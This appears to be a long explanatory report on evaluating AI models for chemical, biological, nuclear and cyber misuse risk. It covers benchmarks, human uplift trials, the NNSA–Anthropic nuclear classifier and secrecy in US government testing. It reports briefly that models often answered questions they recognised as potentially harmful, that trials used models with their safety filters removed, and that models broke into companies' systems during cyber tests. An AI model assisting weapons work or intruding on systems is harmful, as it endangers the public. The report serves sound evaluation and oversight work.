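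DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemists wrote them to resemble ordinary requests that could help with legitimate research or weapons development, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models. Their average score was about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. The models often identified a question's possible harmful use but usually answered it anyway.

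Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. That is a substantial gain, but even with help they did no better than the average model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a similar pattern in biology, where models alone often beat the novices using them. Sehwag gives no score for experienced chemists, so it is hard to say whether 67% is close to specialist ability.

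### What secrecy costs outside reviewers

Researchers were able to find the 405 guessable biology questions in WMDP because anyone can download the test. Outsiders cannot check DualChem or Meta's private sets for guessable questions, errors in the answer key, or harmless organisms that are poor substitutes for dangerous ones. Keeping a test private therefore reduces the chance that models have memorised the answers, but it also makes flaws in the questions more likely to go unnoticed.

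The problem is worse when a company chooses the questions, runs the test and interprets the result for its own model. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and they recommend that outsiders validate the choice. Tests from an independent group such as SecureBio partly solve this, because the developer does not write the questions. Different companies can also run the same test, which makes their models easier to compare.

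Companies could also publish more about private tests without helping attackers. They could report how models score when given only the answer options without the questions, how human experts score, and how often independent specialists disagree with the answer key. Meta publishes the size, format and general design of its two private sets, which is more than many companies do. Adding human scores would make those results much easier to interpret.

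### Knowing an answer and doing the work

Even a well-made question set leaves out much of what an attacker would need. Li and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model would give someone the right information helpfully and in time to use it. The questions also list possible answers, which a person trying to work out why an experiment failed would not have.

BioLP-Bench, one of the public tests in Meta's report, comes closer to that situation. A model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, ignore harmless changes, and answer in its own words. The four models that scored 78–86% on WMDP's biology questions scored only 12.5–25% on BioLP-Bench. Some of the gap exists because the models had no options to guess from, but an evaluator who saw only the WMDP results would probably have overestimated the models' practical usefulness. *Response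 to NIST RFI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns generally that people can easily read too much into a model's success at a specific task.

Results from written tests and physical work can also differ for the same kind of user. In the *LLM Novice Uplift* study, novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the laboratory trial whose results forecasters overestimated. In that trial, novices with models showed no such gain in completed work.

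## Trials with people and harmless substitute tasks

Question sets test a model on its own, but most threat models concern a person using AI. An uplift trial tests the person and the AI together by comparing people who have access to AI with people who do not.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Active Site published in February 2026, reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and forecasters overestimated its result.

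### How a trial works

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. If participants had chosen their group, the most motivated might all have picked AI, and the trial could not have separated the effect of AI from the effect of motivation.

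The internet-only group sets the baseline. Its members could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and read forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that a clean comparison group is getting harder to maintain, because search engines increasingly include AI and participants can use a chatbot at home. Either would make the measured uplift too small. In this trial, four of the 76 admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

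All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to groups. The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The trial therefore measured how the models could help a novice who had bypassed the safeguards.

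Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected the finished samples and shuffled them so that the staff who measured them did not know which participants had used AI. The participants knew whether they were using AI, because this could not be hidden from them. Active Site also registered its main measure in advance, so it could not choose the most striking result afterwards.

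### Why the task is harmless

A trial in which novices tried to make a dangerous virus could injure them and the public, and might break the weapons laws described earlier. It would also teach dozens of people a skill that the researchers hope will stay rare.

Active Site therefore set five safer tasks based on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main measure was whether a participant completed the middle three tasks. An advisory board with specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and approved publication.

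As a further precaution, the team designed tasks that did not together form a single real project. This made the trial safer but less realistic, because participants never had to make the results of one stage work in the next. Active Site accepts that its results do not show whether anyone could complete such a project from start to finish.

### Trials of written plans

The first well-known trials graded written plans rather than laboratory work. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the result as p = 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap between the groups at least this large in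 64% of such trials. A trial with 15 teams can reliably detect an effect only if it is large enough to put the average team with AI ahead of about 93% of the teams without it.

*Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan et al., 2024) reports OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Biologists who used AI scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Each group had 25 people, so the trial would probably have missed an effect unless it put the average AI user ahead of about 79% of those without AI. The results of both studies are consistent with either no effect or a moderate one.

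Anthropic has run planning trials on several of its models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports that a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift. In 2025, people with only the internet scored 25%, while those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 43% (1.70 times as high) and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 63% (2.53 times as high). The 2025 figures are descriptive and come without a significance test.

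Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but none of their plans was fully workable.

### Results in the laboratory

Only nine of Active Site's 153 participants completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The published differences and ratios give these success rates for each task:

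| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% |
| Joining DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For the core tasks together, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%.

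Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised success to about 17%, so it could easily have missed an effect large enough to worry a government.

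The trial makes very large effects unlikely. The interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Righetti's calculation of expected deaths assumed a 10-point gain among people with science degrees. That calculation concerned a different group and virus, but the trial does not support so large a gain from mid-2025 models.

Other measures favour AI somewhat more. The team combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, more of the AI group got that far, and the AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days sooner. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls this a positive trend. That seems fair, but the 21 stages are not independent evidence, because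 anyone who reaches a late stage has already passed the earlier ones. The team also chose the combined analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished.

Two smaller laboratory trials add little. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift among eight people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had five people in each group, and its result tended to favour AI. With groups that small, even if four out of five people succeeded with AI and one out of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in ten.

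The UK government's results look more worrying. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of the Institute's tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The Institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The first finding doesn't contradict Active Site's, because it concerns writing a protocol and Active Site's concerns carrying one out. A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would call for very different responses. Active Site's paper counts the Institute's laboratory work among earlier studies that were very small, short or both.

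### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio, found much larger gains on tasks that people did entirely on a computer. Ten of the 57 novices, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six biology tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and usually did one long coding task each, either with AI or without it. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task.

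People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 5.1% for people without AI, and 0.78 out of 1 on ABC-Bench's DNA design task, against 0.17. On the eighth set, a long virology task, the group without AI scored slightly higher. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so participants needed AI less to find the relevant research.

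The design has weaknesses. The ten people who answered most of the written questions took turns in a fixed rather than random order, and some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave those without AI little reason to spend 90 minutes searching for an answer they could not find. Some of the measured uplift may therefore come from how much easier it is to ask a chatbot than to keep searching.

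### From raw rates to a claimed uplift

The Scale AI and SecureBio paper states that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. It also gives the underlying rates, which were about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Dividing one by the other gives a smaller number:

$$\frac{17\%}{5\%} = 3.4$$

The two figures differ because 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 5% success rate means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, which convert back to a success rate of

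$$\frac{0.219}{1 + 0.219} \approx 18\%.$$

This agrees with the published rate, so the result is sound, but "4.16 times more accurate" overstates it slightly. The overstatement would be far greater if people without AI had done well. From a baseline of 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy only to about 81%, or 1.6 times the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as its main term partly because the phrase does not specify which quantity a study estimates.

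The choice of baseline can matter even more. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 41.3%. The same paper contains three scores to set beside it:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Novices with AI, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 10.4% | 4.0 times |
| Experts with the internet | 31.0% | 1.3 times |
| AI models alone, on average | 41.1% | 1.0 times |

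The first ratio shows how much AI adds for a novice. The second helps show whether a novice with AI can replace an expert, but the comparison is unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90. The third suggests that the novices contributed almost nothing on this test.

Uplift looks even smaller when the comparison group has an earlier model. Anthropic's figures imply that people with Opus 4 scored about 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4, compared with 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet.

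A ratio also has a ceiling, as in the example of Anthropic's fivefold threshold. Reports should give the raw rates for both groups so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

### Why trials and question sets disagree

OpenAI's o3 had matched top virologists on troubleshooting questions, but in the summer of 2025, novices with access to it were no more likely to complete Active Site's core tasks than novices without it. The two 2026 studies used largely the same models, so model quality cannot explain why AI seemed to help so much more at a computer than in a laboratory.

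One explanation is that laboratory work depends on things that text cannot teach. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or good technique look like. But if the limits of text were the main obstacle, AI should have helped least with the most hands-on work. The largest gain in percentage points was in keeping cells alive, which specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. More than half of the internet group also managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on laboratory inexperience to keep people from misusing biology, and this part of the trial supports that warning.

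AI did not help participants join DNA, a task where much of the difficulty lies in planning at a computer. To find out why, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They found that only 29 people in the AI group had gone into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 who requested the right materials and only 12 who succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many people had requested several wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

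The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). The models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a good plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 32% of the whole AI group would have completed the task. In the trial, 16% of the AI group and 18% of the internet group completed it. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work.

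These errors are harder to reconcile with the computer-based trial, in which AI helped novices design pieces of DNA. The participants in that trial had programming experience and a clearly stated problem, while those in Active Site's trial had to work out for themselves what to ask and what information to supply. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that the 2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts than 2026 models do.

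Participants may also have used the AI badly. Two in five people in Active Site's AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone scored 49% on the molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 25%. The novices seem to have rejected or garbled good answers, and those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. But Active Site found no evidence that heavier use of AI led to more success with cells, so encouraging people to use it more may not be enough. A trial could test whether poor use of the AI held participants back by giving one group of AI users several weeks of training instead of four hours.

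The small number of people who finished also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. A true 1.4-fold effect in the laboratory would be much smaller than the effect on written questions, but in the same direction.

Trials also take so long that their results describe old models. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's authors notes that companies launched four new leading models during the trial. The paper came out six months after the last session. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and expect that trials with newer models could show more uplift. Better advice doesn't prove that novices would do better in the lab, but it removes one of the best-documented reasons for their failure. Active Site's result therefore offers little reassurance about the models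 of late 2026.

The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Such a trial can cost less than a question set. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost an estimated $2.9 million. But the trial took four people more than a year, and staff who can run one are scarce. The proposal suits models that a company can withdraw or put behind stronger safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, but not open-weight models.

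### What a harmless task cannot show

Participants in Active Site's trial had a laboratory, a stocked inventory and staff to keep them safe. They did not have to find premises or buy materials in secret, as Aum Shinrikyo did, so their success rates are probably higher than a real novice attacker's would be.

The effect of secrecy on uplift is harder to predict. Secrecy might make AI less useful if the attacker fears that the AI company will report suspicious conversations. It might also make AI much more useful, because someone who can't safely ask a colleague for help could ask a model running on their own computer. Active Site's internet group could not ask anyone for help, which imitates an attacker's isolation fairly well. But both groups could make mistakes openly, order replacement materials and retry as often as they liked.

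Motivation could also push the result either way. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing the study, and 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. A committed attacker might work much harder, but a group of extremists may have no one as capable as an average student volunteer from the Boston area, and its members may quarrel, panic or lose interest, as Aum's leaders did.

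Active Site gave participants 156 hours, in half-days over eight weeks, and forbade them to study the tasks at home. An attacker with two years could read, practise and wait for a better model. A short trial exaggerates AI's importance if AI mainly saves time, because the internet group would eventually catch up, but understates it if AI mainly keeps people from giving up after repeated failures. Active Site's data on the speed of cell culture show that AI could be saving time, but eight weeks is too short to test whether it keeps people from giving up.

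The substitute may be easier to work with than the dangerous organism. Someone handling a real pathogen has to avoid infection, and the pathogen may be harder to grow or easier to ruin than a harmless virus.

Trials with novices also leave out expert attackers, who may need the least help. A team of trained biologists would not need AI to explain how to keep cells alive, but might want its help to design something new. METR's author considers trials with such teams essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure to mark their work against. The harmless substitute is also harder to choose. For a known procedure, researchers can list the steps and copy the safe ones, but for a weapon that nobody has made, they would first have to work out what the steps are.

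## Tests by governments that hold classified information

Private evaluators use harmless substitutes partly because the real information is secret. Government weapons specialists with security clearances have that information, so they can question a model about an actual weapon and recognise an answer that would help someone build one. But they cannot lawfully tell an uncleared company why the answer is dangerous. The company therefore supplies its model, and cleared officials test it on secure computers and give the company only a limited account of the results.

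How much the company learns depends on what officials tell it. If they say only that a model raises no serious concern, the company cannot tell how close the model came to raising one, or whether a slightly better successor would need new safeguards. If they report a problem without describing it, engineers have to guess what to fix. Officials can help more by turning a secret finding into guidance that uncleared staff may read, as American nuclear specialists did for Anthropic.

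### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 its staff began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They looked for ways to misuse the models, for example to develop a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

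The public therefore does not know whether either model could have given meaningful help with a nuclear weapon. Much more is public about a safeguard that grew out of the tests. Anthropic says that after a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave it a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless much as a spam filter sorts email.

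Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether each label was right. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

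In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that most of the prompts were harmful. If $h$ is the harmful share, the only errors came from the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

$$1 - 0.052h = 0.962, \quad \text{which gives } h \approx 0.73.$$

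With about 300 prompts, that leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, a 1% error rate could matter a great deal. If a million conversations touched on nuclear subjects and 100 of them were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

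False alarms appeared once Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected these cases by adding a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together for more context. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts because the red teamers did not know the classifier was running, but Anthropic gives no figures for the catches or the false alarms.

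The arrangement let engineers without access to nuclear secrets build a filter based partly on those secrets, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders cannot check the list or the prompts, or tell whether the NNSA left out some warning signs because they were too sensitive to share. The test would probably not have revealed such an omission, since the prompts came from examples the NNSA was willing to share. The 96% measures how well the filter recognises dangerous questions, so it does not show how well Claude could answer them.

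Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the filter has much to block. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" because a model's abilities are limited by its training data. Khlaaf argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them.

A model might still work out something secret from public sources. John Aristotle Phillips did so in 1976, when, as a Princeton undergraduate, he designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* recounts that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest if models cannot yet combine public facts in this way. The NNSA's red teaming should have produced good evidence of whether they can, but neither side has published it. The Phillips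 case also shows why a company without clearance cannot safely write its own realistic test of weapon design, even from public information.

### Nuclear tests without classified information

OpenAI's early tests of nuclear and radiological knowledge show what a company can do without classified information. The *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, describes these tests. For one question set, OpenAI used information that it calls "unclassified but potentially sensitive", including tacit knowledge and planning. A senior member of its national security team also found nine specialists, who questioned a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

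Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions for two of the tests. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 70% on one of them with its safeguards in place. Scores had improved significantly between GPT-4o and an early version of o1, then levelled off.

A specialist like Hecla can judge whether an answer agrees with the open literature. Judging how far the same answer would take someone towards a working weapon may require secret design information. The 70% therefore measures nuclear expertise, and it is hard to infer risk from it. OpenAI could describe its tests in public but could not compare the answers with classified information. The NNSA could make such a comparison, but Anthropic could not publish the result.

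### Agreements with government testers

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, has a broader remit than the NNSA, which covers only nuclear weapons. In August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models for national security risks before release. That October, President Biden instructed the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

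The centre and its British counterpart tested o1 before release, but OpenAI left their results out of the system card, so readers had to rely on the two institutes to publish them.

In May 2026 the centre reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements build on earlier voluntary ones, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Under them, officials work in classified environments and test versions of the models with some or all of the safeguards removed. This prevents a model's refusals from hiding what it can do. The results therefore show what an attacker could get from a model after defeating its safeguards, which may be more than an ordinary user could get.

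The centre has few resources for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's annual funding at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In April, a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute, NIST, is now also the centre's acting director.

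Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and if the centre no longer published its findings, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had been softened.

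### A classified benchmark for hacking

In 2026 the US government moved part of its testing towards the intelligence agencies. Shortly beforehand, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited reports that intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities.

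The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

A second part of the order called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. These partners get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

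The benchmarking process applies only to cyber capabilities. The order does not create a similar process for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so a model could fall below the NSA's threshold and still be dangerous in other ways.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, points out in Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can refuse to take part in the programme but "can't decline the label", which depends on a benchmark the company can neither see nor challenge. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn how its model performed.

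The Commerce Department had already shown that it could act without a company's agreement. According to *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, the department issued a directive to Anthropic on June 12. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department relied on export-control law rather than the new order, and lifted the controls on June 30. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. Developers therefore have reason to care how officials assess their models, even if they stay out of the voluntary programme.

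The White House announced on August 3 that the framework for voluntary AI safety tests was complete. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems during cyber tests, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. A White House official did not immediately say what the government's tests would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters).

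The tests and the threshold are classified, and the White House did not publish the framework, although it is unclassified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

Some of the framework's contents leaked when people briefed at a White House meeting described it to Axios. According to *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that by September, even companies in the process were relying largely on memory of what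 officials had shown them.

A company in that position would struggle to predict whether its next model would be covered. It could run its own cyber tests, but it would not know whether they resembled the NSA's or what score would lead to coverage. Companies that officials did not brief know even less, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that such firms may stay out for that reason. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating.

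### The halt to public reports

CAISSI, then called CAISI, had been publishing some of its own evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a news tracker entry, says that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre in June to stop until agencies had implemented the executive order. The framework was complete in August, but in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

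The centre still contributes to some public work. In late October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop describes it as the company's first benchmark through its partnership with CAISSI. DualChem does not replace the centre's own reports on how particular models performed.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing research on frontier AI models. Budd argues in his letter that published findings help benchmark developers and other researchers (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The centre had also reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and those findings helped American businesses decide what to avoid.

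Budd praises the NSA's expertise and does not object to its involvement. Budd asks that the two agencies work together and that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". That wording would let CAISI keep a dangerous detail secret while publishing the rest of a report.

### The case for and against secrecy

The White House argues that parts of the process must stay secret because national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This is a strong argument for keeping the test questions secret. A realistic cyber test might include an unfixed software flaw or reveal which techniques an intelligence agency knows about. Published questions also become less useful once models have seen them in training. There is also a case for hiding the threshold, because a developer that knew it could adjust a model to score just below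 it.

Withholding the rules for taking part is much harder to justify. An unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and, in a post on X that Fortune quotes, objected to regulating such important technology through secret, voluntary rules.

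Some critics want a different agency in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to create a civilian-led system, wants oversight in an agency where it "can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies in September to obtain the framework. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that models need rigorous safety testing but that the public should know how the government decides which ones to approve. The group is asking for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access. It is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so independent evaluators would still not see the test even if the lawsuit fully succeeded.

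Protect Democracy argues that evaluators studying the Hugging Face breach cannot know whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. Without this information, several groups might build the same test while nobody builds another that is needed.

The complaint contrasts this with what happened after the breach itself. On August 26, about six weeks after the breach, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Their access depended on OpenAI, which had invited them to investigate, but other researchers could at least read and criticise the findings.

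In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It also warns that no outside experts are in a position to catch errors in the classified process.

This worry seems reasonable given the experience with public tests. Outside researchers found the guessable questions in WMDP, but only a small group of officials could find a similar flaw in a classified test. The agencies also have their own problems. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which helps run the process, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the NSA's leadership went through a political purge in 2025.

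A government's own staff may well review its tests thoroughly, but outsiders cannot confirm this, and the reviewers may share the question writers' assumptions.

### Testing when both sides have secrets

The federation proposes a second group of cleared reviewers. The Defense Department would select some federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for federal use.

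This would add time and cost, but it would allow someone outside the NSA to find a bad question or a badly chosen threshold without making either public. However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of AI companies, because they rely on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre might therefore hesitate to tell the agency that its benchmark is wrong. Using cleared reviewers also would not address Budd's concern, because other researchers cannot learn from work they never see.

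The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Officials could publish these without revealing anything about the test, and companies would then know how to qualify.

The NNSA and Anthropic used artificial prompts because each had information it could not share with the other. In Anthropic's view, getting a security agency and a private company to work together was harder than the technical work. Artificial prompts suit a filter, because specialists can agree on whether a question is worrying without writing down the answer. They are less suited to testing a model's knowledge, because someone has to compare the model's answers with the correct ones.

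Technical tools such as secure enclaves could reduce how much each side has to reveal. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. A company could load its model and the government could load its questions and answers. The enclave could release only a score, so the company would not see the test and the government would not get a copy of the model. Both would have to trust the chip and the marking software. An enclave is also poorly suited to red teaming, in which a specialist reads each answer before deciding what to ask next.

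A disguised answer key needs less equipment. The government would run each correct answer through a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse, and give the company the questions and the strings. The company would hash its model's answers the same way and count the matches.

This protects an answer only if it is hard to guess. If a question has four options, anyone could run all four through the function and see which one matches. Even a six-digit number has only a million possible values, which a computer can try almost at once. The questions also remain readable, and may themselves be sensitive.

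Nuclear secrets raise a further difficulty, because the company would learn from a match that its model had produced a correct classified answer. It would then hold the secret that the disguised answer key was supposed to protect. For the most sensitive questions, cleared staff probably still have to read the answers, and the company has to accept a limited account of what they found.

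## What misuse of released models shows

Once a model is on the market, its developer can learn from company records who tries to misuse it, how skilled they seem and what they want help with. Testing before release could not have revealed this. The developer needs no security clearance to read these records, though it often cannot tell who is behind an account or what they intend.

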